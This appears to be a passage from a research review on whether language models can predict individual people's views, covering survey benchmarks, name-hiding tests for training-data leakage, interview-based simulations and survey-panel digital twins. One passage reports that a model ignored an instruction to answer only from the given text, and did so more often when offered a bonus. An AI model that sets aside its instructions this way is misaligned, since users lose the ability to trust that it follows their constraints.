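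Some of the errors came from exaggerating differences between groups. For example, respondents used a scale to answer whether individuals or the government should provide for people. The share who chose the high end varied by less than 5 percentage points between education levels, but by 74 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions. A model that ties answers this closely to education would have trouble predicting the views of anyone who doesn't fit the pattern.

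Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SocioBench*, report accuracy by continent. They gave models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the International Social Survey Programme and counted exact matches. These are the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| | Religion | Social inequality | Social networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 34.4% | 29.6% | 37.4% |
| Asia | 38.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
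| Europe | 42.5% | 37.8% | 36.6% |
| North America | 38.3% | 37.6% | 36.3% |
| South America | 34.3% | 31.8% | 33.4% |

In SocioBench, the model did worse for Africans than for Europeans on religion and inequality, but not on social networks. Part of the gap may arise because Europeans agree with each other more on those first two subjects. The benchmark's only simple baseline is random guessing, which can't show whether they do.

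Results for individual countries are harder to find. SocioBench has 500 people per topic from 25 to 39 countries, or about 13 to 20 per country. Chen and colleagues tested about 23 answers per country across 16 questions. Both samples are too small to show how accurate a model is for Nigerians or Indonesians.

The best country-level evidence is for a single question, how satisfied people are with their lives. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while an ordinary regression was off by 1.37. When the models made predictions from people's circumstances, their errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 were most accurate in the Netherlands and least accurate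 in Ethiopia. But Gemma 3 was most accurate in Iraq and least accurate in Mexico, so the ranking of countries depends on the model.

The study also found that extra income goes with a bigger rise in life satisfaction in less developed countries than in more developed ones, but the models predicted nearly the same rise in both. For a poor Ethiopian, as for Elena, the model would be using a relationship that doesn't hold where she lives.

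Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used personas that describe the values, religion, trust in others and demographics of people from 12 countries. GPT-4o predicted 52.8% of their answers correctly, about the same as giving everyone the most common answer to each question (52.6%). The best model, after extra training on other questions from the same survey, reached 57.9%. Giving everyone their country's most common answer would have scored 63.2%, though this figure is slightly inflated because the most common answers were taken from the same data used for scoring.

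That extra training also made the predictions for people from some countries nearly identical. Ziaei measured the spread of the predictions in each country as a share of the spread in people's real answers. For the best model, this share was 70% to 87% in WEIRD countries and 11% in Nigeria. This is a group-level figure, but with so little variation, most Nigerians must be getting much the same prediction whatever their persona contains.

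One figure in the Korean nuclear study comes close to an individual test. After reading a summary of both sides' arguments, personas disagreed with the original answers of their real counterparts 30% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Predicting that everyone wanted to finish the reactors would have been wrong for 43% of people. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models because the real people answered before seeing any such material.

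All of these tests used short profiles, so they give little evidence of how a model would perform if given a long record of a Korean's or a Nigerian's own opinions.

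## Experiments that hide a well-known name from the model

A model answering for a Korean or Nigerian survey respondent has only the profile to use, but when it answers for Bernie Sanders, its training data may also include his speeches. If a tester gives it a file of his votes on trade and it correctly states his view on student debt, the tester can't tell from the score whether the model inferred the answer or recalled it.

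Researchers can look for this kind of leakage by hiding the name and leaving everything else unchanged. If the score drops, part of it probably depended on the name. Much of this work uses characters from novels and television, because these characters dominate the tests for role-playing chatbots.

### Replacing the name with a placeholder

Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, replaced the character's name with a placeholder meaning "anonymous character" and left the description as it was. A line about Harry Potter's friends Ron and Hermione became one about an anonymous character's friends Ron and Hermione. After the model answered, they put the real name back so that the placeholder couldn't affect the scoring.

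On a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters, a separate scoring model rated the answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for character consistency, which covers both knowledge of the character's life and acting and talking like the character:

| Model | Name shown | Name hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |

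Only GPT-4o's drop is statistically significant, and it is small for a scale with a range of 4. The drop came mostly from the rating for behavior, which fell from 2.839 to 2.607. The rating for accurate knowledge barely moved (3.029 to 2.986), although one would expect a famous name to help the model recall facts.

Some of the drop in GPT-4o's score without names may have had little to do with knowledge. Peng and Chen also had models take a personality test in the role of the character, then added the resulting personality type to the prompt. On the 43 characters in this comparison, this raised GPT-4o's consistency score without names from 2.801 to 2.975, a gain nearly twice as large as the drop from removing the names. The type came from the model's own test answers, so it probably encouraged a livelier performance rather than supplying missing facts.

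On a second benchmark, GPT-4o-mini compared answers written with and without the character's name. It compared each pair in both orders, and an answer won only if it was picked both times. Answers written with the name won more often. However, the judging prompt included the character's real name and an instruction to reward richer knowledge and memories of the role. An answer could therefore win by including many facts from the training data, without making better use of the description.

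### Renaming characters in stories

Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict what a character will do next in *ACTOR*. Each of the 17,560 questions, drawn from 143 literary works, lists the character's real action and three invented ones that suit the scene but not the character. The model normally gets a profile, earlier events and the current scene, without the title or character names. Adding the title and names raised every model's accuracy. Three models that Gao and colleagues had trained on anonymized stories gained 0.51 to 1.82 percentage points, and the others gained more. Without the title and names, the best of the other models still chose correctly 78.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

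*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama whose characters often insult each other politely. Models had to work out what a speaker really meant or what a listener privately concluded. For 508 of the questions, the researchers replaced every name, alias and title containing a name, but kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships. They did this twice, with a different set of new names each time.

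| Model | Original names | New names (average of two sets) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91% | 58.17% | −9.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81% | 58.27% | −3.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50% | 52.66% | −3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.22% | 32.48% | −3.74 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on expert commentary | 63.39% | 64.07% | +0.69 |

Renaming changed which model came first. Qwen3.8-Max led by 4.5 points with the original names but trailed the much smaller trained model by 5.9 points with the new ones. A developer who used the original-name scores to choose a model for unknown people would have picked the wrong one.

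The trained model's steady score doesn't prove that it relied on reasoning alone, because it was trained on material from the same drama and could still have recognized the plot. The choice of new names also affected the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 56.69% with one set and 59.84% with the other, so a test with only one set could be off by a few points.

*Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) reports the largest drop, after replacing characters' names with names from another culture. GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying which character in a television show spoke each line fell from 78.2% to 32.0%. Its accuracy on questions about characters' personalities fell only from 56% to 52%. A script shows word for word who spoke each line, but questions about personality require judgment. By analogy, leakage should matter more when a model predicts a senator's recorded vote than when it guesses which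 reply to a cooking question she would like.

Renamed stories might be harder to follow, so Jiang and Ferraro also gave them to people. Human accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Only three people took part, all graduate students, but two of them had never seen the show and so could not have relied on memory of it.

### What remains and what disappears

A description can identify someone even when the name is removed. One anonymized example in *ACTOR* describes a man who used to be cold and dismissive of the poor but has resolved to change. When his clerk arrives late, he pretends to be severe, then raises the clerk's salary and tells him to put more coal on the fire. Most readers will recognize him as Ebenezer Scrooge, and a language model probably would too.

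Other people's names also reveal who the character is. In one of Peng and Chen's examples, a model playing an unnamed Draco Malfoy still mentions Potter, Longbottom and Gryffindor. Peng and Chen acknowledge both problems. A model that recognizes the character anyway keeps much of its advantage, so the drop after hiding a name tends to understate the leakage.

But hiding a name can also remove hints about sex, age and ethnicity, which have nothing to do with fame. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that models inferred voters' race from their names about equally well for people who registered after the training data ended. The mechanic's name would offer similar hints. Replacing a senator's name with an invented one that suggests the same sex and background would keep these hints, but using a placeholder would remove them.

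A control model can help show whether hiding a name affects results by blocking the model's memory or by removing information it needs to make a judgment. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) had a model judge claims with and without the names of people, places and organizations. Hiding the names cut the share of true claims it accepted from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because the model also rejected more false claims. They ran the same test on an older model whose training had ended before the outcomes were known, and its result moved in the opposite direction. This makes it unlikely that the masked claims had just become harder to judge. A tester could similarly use a model trained before a politician became famous.

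A famous name can also mislead a model. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that hiding names lowered scores on some benchmarks but raised them on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and suggested that names trigger false associations. In WikiPersona, Ellen DeGeneres's name could similarly lead a model to recommend vegan recipes, although she is no longer vegan. If a name helps on some questions and hurts on others, hiding it may barely change the average score even though the model relies on it heavily.

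### Tests on real people

Li, Gong and Jiang (2024), in *Political Actor Agent*, used GPT-4o-mini to predict votes in the US House of Representatives. They gave it a profile of each member with personal details, facts about the district, bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. To check whether the model was recalling votes from its training data, they changed the profiles in several ways:

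| Change to the profiles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.8% |
| Random numbers in place of names and bill numbers | 90.8% |
| Names swapped between members with different positions | 90.1% |
| Past votes removed | 83.4% |

Hiding the names and bill numbers lowered the score by one point, while removing the past votes lowered it by more than eight. This is some of the best evidence that a model can predict a real public figure from a record without needing the name. But the profiles still included party, committees, education and birthplace, which together would identify many members. A member's party also predicts most votes in Congress, so the model's memory of the member may have added little. Li and colleagues didn't test anyone outside Congress, and the mechanic's records would not include 20 votes on bills.

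The swapped names seem to be stronger evidence, because a model that looked up votes by name should have done much worse with the wrong name. However, models may ignore what they know about a person when the text contradicts it and still use it when the text doesn't answer the question. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, found this pattern in an experiment with 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia.

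Wang and Song asked three models to label short texts about a person, not to imitate anyone. The models had to give the person's occupation, age group and country using only the text, and to answer "cannot determine" if it didn't say. They were given the same texts with famous names and with invented ones. When a text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for example by describing them as a plumber in Winnipeg, no model ever answered from memory.

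When the text gave no relevant information, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash still didn't use prior knowledge of these facts, but GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes did. It gave the celebrity's real occupation 17.0% of the time, age group 14.9% and country 6.8%, but never did so when the names were invented. For example, it classified Sheryl Crow as an entertainer after reading only that she likes long walks and has a vegetable garden. When the instructions promised a bonus for specific answers, it gave the real occupation 29.3% of the time.

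Tests of individual alignment combine these two conditions, because the personal record usually doesn't contain the answer to a held-out question and the tester wants a specific answer, not "cannot determine". Leakage could therefore be more common in such tests than in Wang and Song's main experiment, even for the two models that resisted it there.

Hiding the name stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from using these facts. So did a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. With the reminder, the model still sees the name and its hints about sex and background, but it became worse at reporting a person's sex when the text made that clear.

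Neither method solves the problem that a politician's positions can reveal who they are. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) tested how simulated citizens reacted to posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, with the names removed or exchanged. They point out that "Anonymisation hides names but not positions". For example, only the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, could have written a post that speaks for the government. A simple keyword search flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one of the three names. Similarly, a tester can't remove a senator's positions from her record, because they are the evidence the model should be using.

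### Fame and what a model knows

Models know more about things that people write and read about often. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.50 between how well models recognized something and the number of Wikipedia language editions that covered it. Page views predicted recognition even better. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a small Llama model recalled correctly only 5% of the time for the subjects with the fewest page views. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the training text itself and concludes that exposure to a subject in that text explains models' judgments of its popularity.

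*Same question, different history* (2026) examined which people models name when several have a claim to the same achievement. The size of a claimant's Wikipedia article did not significantly predict whether a model named them (odds ratio 1.15, 95% interval 0.97 to 1.37). Models were significantly more likely to name a claimant when asked in that person's national language (odds ratio 1.50). A Bulgarian politician might therefore benefit more from leakage in a Bulgarian test than in an English one.

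Differences also shrink among people who are already very famous. The models in Wang and Song's study recognized 89% to 99% of the celebrities even in the least-viewed third. How long the attention lasted mattered more than the number of views. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the occupation 30.7% of the time for people with sustained attention, compared with 7.3% for those whose page views had spiked in a single month. A tester who finds no difference between very famous and slightly less famous people can't conclude that fame is irrelevant, because the model may have learned a lot about both groups.

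Training data does include some ordinary people. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, estimate that one large public dataset of captioned web images includes at least 136,000 pictures of résumés. But a model is much less likely to recall a page that appeared once in its training data than facts that appeared in thousands of articles.

Asking a model whether it knows someone is a poor way to find out. In Wang and Song's study, GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14.5% of the invented names, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.9%. Yeste and colleagues used a better check before their experiment. They asked their model 20 times about each party leader, including which party the person led, and did the same for invented names. The model named the right party every time and never recognized an invented name.

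### A comparison with three groups

None of these experiments compares public figures with ordinary people. To measure how much fame contributes to a score, a tester would need three sets of results: famous people with their names, the same famous people with invented names, and ordinary people with invented names. The records for both groups should be the same length and kind, since 500 words about a senator's votes reveal more about her politics than 500 words about gearboxes reveal about an engineer's.

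The gap between named famous people and ordinary people then splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{famous, named}} - S_{\text{ordinary}} = \left(S_{\text{famous, named}} - S_{\text{famous, hidden}}\right) + \left(S_{\text{famous, hidden}} - S_{\text{ordinary}}\right)$$

S is the average score. The first bracket is the effect of the name. The second combines everything else that distinguishes the groups, including more constrained opinions and any clues in the record that allow the model to recognize the person. Invented scores show how this works:

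| People in the test | Own name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The name accounts for 0.07 of the 0.16 gap between 0.80 and 0.64, and everything else accounts for 0.09. The table also includes ordinary people with their own names, an optional comparison that takes little extra work. Their names raise the score by 0.01, perhaps because names are clues to age or background. Subtracting this from 0.07 gives an estimate of 0.06 for leakage through famous names.

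To investigate the other 0.09, the tester could ask the model to guess who each anonymized record belongs to. If famous people score well only when the model guesses correctly, recognition is a likely explanation. It would not be certain, because people with distinctive opinions may be both easier to recognize and easier to predict. Repeating the test with a model trained before these people became famous would help separate the two explanations.

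All participants should answer the same questions themselves. If GPT-4 supplied the ground truth for the celebrities, as in WikiPersona, a named celebrity's score could rise just because both models share a public image of that person. Senators and film stars would be hard to survey, but Coppock and Green surveyed members of an American elite. Most members of such an elite have constrained opinions without being famous, so including them as a fourth group would help show how much of the remaining gap comes from constraint and how much from fame.

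The name's effect would be easiest to measure, because each famous person serves as their own comparison. Measuring the gap between famous and ordinary people requires a bigger sample. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 within each group, 50 people per group would give a margin of error of about ±0.04, and 200 per group would give about ±0.02.

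## Models of ordinary people built from long interviews

A tester can separate fame from a long personal record by conducting long interviews with people who aren't famous. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults in the summer of 2024. They kept the transcripts private and replaced participants' names with pseudonyms, so a language model had almost no chance of recognizing anyone from its training data. The study is some of the best evidence on how well models can predict ordinary people when given plenty of information about them.

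### Recruitment, interview and prompt

Bovitz, a survey company, recruited the participants online, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant earned $60 for a first session, which included the interview and a set of tests, and another $30 for repeating the tests about two weeks later.

An AI with a synthetic voice conducted the interviews, and participants knew this before they began. It followed a shortened script from the American Voices Project, a large interview study of Americans' lives. Researchers outside the team had written the script, which made it harder to tailor the interview to the tests. The script opens by asking for the person's life story and goes on to subjects such as politics, religion, health, arrests and debts. After each answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. If someone remembered enjoying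 nature in New Hampshire as a child, for example, it might ask about favorite trails. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words in two hours.

Park and colleagues predicted a participant's answers by putting the whole interview transcript into a model's prompt with up to four test questions and telling the model to answer as that person would. The latest version of the paper uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For comparison, the same model also made predictions from a demographics-only persona (age, gender, race, ideology and party), from the participant's short written self-description, from the participant's other survey answers, and from the interview and survey answers together.

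### Results by task

The tests included questions from the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire and five games played for real money. The survey column shows exact matches, so higher is better. The other columns show average errors, so lower is better.

| Information given to the model | Survey: exact matches | Personality: error on a 1–5 scale | Games: error on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
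| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| *Most common or average answer for everyone* | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| *Participants themselves, two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the General Social Survey, using the interview raised accuracy nine points above that of demographics alone. Survey answers raised it just as much, and the two together did better than either, so they must contain partly different information. Interviews worked better for questions about people's work and background, while survey answers worked better for most political and moral attitudes.

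The self-descriptions added nothing on this test. One example in the paper comes from a 20-year-old New Yorker who likes sports, nature, restaurants and time with family. That would not help anyone guess the writer's views on gun permits. An ordinary user who fills in a chatbot's "about me" box may well write something similar.

The personality questionnaire measures five traits, including extraversion and openness. Predicting these traits from demographics was no more accurate than predicting the average score for everyone. Using interviews reduced the error moderately, and using survey answers reduced it more.

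None of the information helped predict people's choices in the games. In one game, participants divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. The interviews contained little evidence about such choices. Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and found a basis for predicting someone's choice in only 5.5% of cases. People may also describe themselves as more or less generous than they are with real money. In a game where participants contributed to a shared pot, they put in 74% of their money on average, compared with 54% for the simulations based on interviews.

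Park and colleagues raised survey accuracy further by training a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. The model reached 75.2% when given interviews and survey answers, but only 62.2% when given demographics alone. Even a model trained on the test questions therefore needed information about the individual to reach the higher accuracy.

### The replicated experiments

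Participants and their simulations also took part in five published experiments. In one, people read about a nursing home employee who switched patients' medications, either deliberately or by accident, and the researchers checked whether the deliberate version made readers more interested in assigning blame. These experiments test whether simulations reproduce the average effect on a group, so a good result would be only weak evidence of individual alignment.

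The first version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), reported a correlation of 0.98 between the effects on participants and on their simulations. Nearly all of that correlation came from the nursing home experiment, for which the preprint listed effects of 9.45 for participants and 12.59 for simulations. Participants' other four effects were all below 1, so this one pair of values would have made the correlation high almost regardless of the rest. After Park and colleagues corrected the nursing home figures to 0.41 and 0.55, the correlation for the same model fell to 0.68.

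When Claude Opus 5.5 was given the interviews, the effects it simulated had a correlation of 0.91 with the real effects, but because there were only five experiments, the confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.99. The simulated effects were also too large, typically by a factor of five, so anyone who used them to choose a sample size would recruit far too few people.

### Why the headline figure changed

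The preprint became known for a normalised accuracy of 0.85 on the General Social Survey. A second version, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, reported 0.83 for interviews alone and 0.86 for interviews combined with survey answers. The latest version reports 0.88 and 0.92, respectively. All these figures come from the same participants.

| Normalised accuracy | GPT-4o, 177 questions (preprint) | GPT-4o, 150 questions | Claude Opus 5.5, 150 questions |
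|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Interview | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | – | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The first drop came from removing 27 questions that the interview had also asked in nearly the same words, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year. The later rise came from changing the model. But the newer model also did better when given only demographics, so the advantage of an interview shrank slightly, from 0.14 in the preprint to 0.12 and then 0.11. Giving everyone the most common answer would already score about 0.75.

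The preprint also found that interviews predicted people better than survey answers did, but in the latest version the two do equally well. In the preprint, the researchers hid every answer in the same category as the question being predicted. In the main results of the latest version, they hide only the answer to that question, so a model predicting someone's view of sex before marriage can see their view of sex between young teenagers. This gives survey answers an advantage on questions that resemble others in the survey, and a user's chat history would rarely contain such closely related information.

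### Shortened and summarized interviews

Park and colleagues also removed a random 80% of each participant's questions and answers to test how much of the interview the model needed. This left about 1,300 of the participant's words on average. Survey accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics.

Another test used a bullet-point summary in place of each transcript. Accuracy was 68.7%, so the model was mostly using what people said rather than how they said it.

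The first result is encouraging for people with short records, but a random fifth of this interview still covers many parts of a person's life. Somebody could type 1,300 words to a chatbot about a gearbox without mentioning religion, money or politics. The experiment shows that the model can work with less detail on a wide range of subjects, but it didn't test the model on a detailed record about a single subject.

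### Gaps between groups

The preprint reported that interviews made accuracy more equal across political and racial groups, but the latest version only partly supports this. The table shows the gap in survey accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups the model predicted best and worst. The last column shows the same gap in how consistently participants repeated their own answers.

| Groups compared | Demographics | Interview | Interview and survey answers | Participants' own consistency |
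|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Race | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Compared with demographics, interviews alone did not significantly reduce the political gap, and they roughly doubled the racial gap. In the preprint, interviews had reduced the political gap from 12.4 points to 7.9 and the racial gap from 3.3 to 2.1. A finding about fairness can evidently depend on which model researchers use.

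The model was least accurate for people who had not finished high school and for those with the lowest family incomes. When it had interviews, it also did worst with political moderates. A test on public figures tends to leave these people out, so it would probably overstate accuracy even if leakage were impossible. The gaps are only a few points, though, and the same groups were less consistent in their own answers. Only 24 people in the sample had not finished high school, so the estimate for them is rough.

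The simulations also had more ideological constraint than the participants. Even those based on two-hour interviews made people seem somewhat more like politicians than they were. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for participants, 0.43 for simulations based on interviews, and 0.57 for those based on demographics. Some exaggeration is hard to avoid, because a model's best guess leaves out the randomness in people's answers. An ordinary statistical model with access to survey answers also exaggerated how closely opinions were connected, but less than the language model did.

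### Criticisms and replies

Some survey answers remained in the transcripts after duplicate questions were removed. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for them and found that participants had stated the answers to 10.5% of their survey questions in the interview and implied the answers to another 31%. For instance, somebody who said they had been on disability for 17 years was unlikely to have a supervisor at work. Participants had stated the answers to only 2% of questions about political attitudes and voting. When participants had neither stated nor implied an answer, the model's predictions were still about five points more accurate with an interview than with demographics.

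The same model made the predictions and the labels, so the labels could have missed clues the model had used. But if the aim is individual alignment, finding an answer in the transcript is legitimate, since a good assistant should remember what its user has said. The more serious problem is that the score depends on how well the interview covers the topics in the test.

A second criticism concerns correlation. For personality and the games, the main results use the correlation across one person's scores, which can be high even if the model can't tell people apart. In response, the latest version also reports correlations across people. These are the figures for simulations based on interviews:

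| | Across one person's scores | Across people | Participants' retest, across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Games | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The personality result holds up reasonably well, because at 0.56 the model could tell people apart to a useful degree. The games result mostly doesn't hold up. The headline result for the General Social Survey uses exact matches, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

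Academic researchers can apply for participants' survey answers, the simulations' answers and each person's scores, and the code is public. The interviews remain closed because they include sensitive stories that are hard to anonymize, so outsiders can check the scores but can't rerun the predictions. This restriction matters more than usual because three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and two others have a financial interest in that company or a similar one. The study's design, data collection and first analyses came before either company existed.

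*Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes a research program on AI copies of people, treats the study as the strongest evidence that a model can match a particular person, but points out that the tests cover only questionnaires and set tasks. Nobody who knew the participants judged the simulations in conversation. The participants also didn't say whether they liked a chatbot's replies, so the study doesn't show that an interview would make a chatbot more useful to them.

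### Who agrees to a two-hour interview

The participants were far more ordinary than the celebrities in WikiPersona. About 31% had incomes below $35,000, and fewer than 4% had $200,000 or more. Most had no bachelor's degree, and their average age was 48.

The interviewees were still unusual in some ways. All of them had signed up for paid online research, spoke English, and were willing to tell an AI about their health, debts and experiences with the police. Only 2.3% had not finished high school, compared with a quota of 10.6%. Democrats made up 35.3%, compared with a quota of 27.0%, and people aged 65 or over were slightly underrepresented.

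Participants also had to return two weeks later to answer the same questions. By Bovitz's count, 72% of the 1,458 people who completed the first session completed the second. People who return may be more careful than average, and people who can talk about themselves for two hours may have clearer opinions. Both traits would make them easier to predict. Reweighting by age or education wouldn't fully correct for this.

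The larger obstacle to transfer is the interview. Before it, these people were as obscure as the retired mechanic. Afterwards, the model had thousands of words about their families, jobs, beliefs and finances, organized by a script that covered most of the topics in a social survey. The study shows that a model can predict many of the answers of people who aren't famous, but somebody has to collect the information about them first.

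Park and colleagues suggest adding records of behavior, and cite earlier work in which a model used people's everyday computer activity, recorded with their consent, to predict what they did later. Such records would take less effort to collect than an interview and are closer to what ordinary users already leave behind. They might also help predict behavior, which interviews failed to do, although a log of the mechanic's searches for gearboxes would still reveal little about her confidence in banks.

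## Models of ordinary people built from survey panels

A survey panel is a group of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires repeatedly. Researchers can build a digital twin from a panel member's earlier answers, then ask that person new questions and check whether the twin predicted the answers. Panel members are as obscure as the people Park and colleagues interviewed, so a model has to rely on their records instead of information about them from its training data.

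### The Twin-2K-500 panel

Toubia and colleagues recruited participants in early 2025 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. A sample of 2,509 Americans, chosen to match the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, answered the first questionnaire. Two more followed at weekly intervals, and a fourth repeated some of the earlier questions two weeks after that. The dataset consists of the 2,058 people (82%) who finished all four.

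Of the 500 questions, 279 come from personality tests, 85 test reasoning and knowledge, 34 measure economic preferences such as attitudes to risk, and 14 cover demographics. The remaining 88 are the held-out questions, 48 from well-known psychology experiments and 40 on whether the participant would buy a product at a given price. The twins' accuracy of 71.7%, which is 87.7% of the participants' test-retest consistency, therefore mostly describes responses to psychology experiments and decisions about what to buy.

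The twins often gave more sensible or accurate answers than the people they modeled. One question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. In another experiment, seeing a high or low number pulled people's guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations toward that number, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54.

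A model can't rely on memorized facts about an obscure person, but it may still have memorized the test question. Peng and colleagues later found a probable example. In a famous experiment on organ donation, people tended to keep whichever option was preselected. The panel members didn't show this tendency for organ donation, but they did in a less familiar test about green energy plans. Their digital twins showed it for organ donation but not for green energy, as one would expect if the famous experiment was in the model's training data.

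Changing the method made little difference to accuracy. Toubia and colleagues tried 12 combinations of models and ways of presenting the records, including extra training on 500 participants, and all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

### Nineteen new studies with the same people

Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues invited the panel back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They preregistered the studies, recording the outcomes and the main measures of performance in advance. The topics included sharing news, hiring by algorithm, luxury goods, online privacy and the creativity of ideas. A total of 1,784 panel members took part, each in an average of seven or eight studies.

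Each participant's twin then answered the same questions, with the same wording where versions differed. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with the participant's full survey record in the prompt. For comparison, the researchers also gave the model only 14 demographic traits, or no personal information.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
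| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| *Random answers, no model* | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the twins' advantage over random answers came from general knowledge of how people respond. The model beat random answers by 0.105 with no information about the person and by 0.119 with the full record. On a scale from 1 to 7, that difference brought the average guess less than a tenth of a point closer to the person's answer. The difference between the full record and demographics alone could be due to chance (p = 0.37).

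The correlations are more favorable to the twins. They were positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and clearly higher with the full record than with demographics alone. Even without personal information, the model's correlation isn't zero, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model's answers changed with the version.

An average correlation of 0.197 is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The figure is not corrected for inconsistency in people's own answers, but the correction would probably not raise it much. If people's repeated answers to these questions correlated at 0.5, the standard correction would raise 0.197 only to about 0.28.

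### Why correlation rose but accuracy barely moved

As in the example of the two people who felt a lack of control, a model can rank people better without getting any closer to their answers. There is also a mathematical reason to expect only a small gain in accuracy. Suppose that a model's guesses are right on average and it adjusts them for each person by the ideal amount. Then

$$\text{typical error} = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

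where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and r is the correlation across people. A correlation of 0.145 reduces the error by 1.1% compared with guessing the average for everyone, and a correlation of 0.197 reduces it by 2.0%. Even a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it by only 13%.

Raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 should therefore cut the remaining error by about 0.9%. With demographics alone, the average error was 0.254 of the scale, so the cut would be about 0.002, which matches the difference in the table. The match is this close partly by luck, since the twins' average answers were typically off by about a third of a standard deviation. But the calculation shows that a statistically solid improvement in correlation can barely help a single user who wants the right answer.

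### What the records could and couldn't tell the model

On average, the full-record twins' answers differed from their humans' answers by 0.252 of the scale. They differed by 0.175 from the answers the model gave with no personal information, and by 0.132 from those it gave with demographics alone. The twin of a retired mechanic would thus tend to answer more like the model given only her demographics than like the mechanic herself.

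The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. When one study asked about the education of participants' fathers, almost all the twins answered that their father had only completed high school. In the study of online privacy, the twins ranked advertising practices by intrusiveness much as people did, but their answers barely predicted which participants felt more intruded upon.

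To find out whether the fault lay with the model or the records, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model separately for each outcome. Unlike the twins, it could learn from other participants' answers to the same question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with training data from 650 people, so the records seem to contain limited information about these outcomes. The twins still did respectably without those answers, matching the correlation it reached with about 180 people and the accuracy it reached with about 75.

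A record probably helps more when it is closely related to the question. The correlation for feeling a lack of control was 0.555, far above average, and the records include tests of anxiety, depression and several related traits. They contain much less about online advertising. Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions more than these records did, but the interview script covered many of the topics in the test.

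Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the panel's earlier answers. None was significantly better than GPT-4.1. Later models may do better, since Claude Opus 5.5 improved the predictions in the interview study.

### Education, income and political moderation

Peng and colleagues also examined which participants had the most accurate twins. They calculated each twin's accuracy across all the outcomes and trained another model to predict it from the participant's demographic traits. With the other traits held constant, twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, or moderate political views, and for those who attended religious services moderately often.

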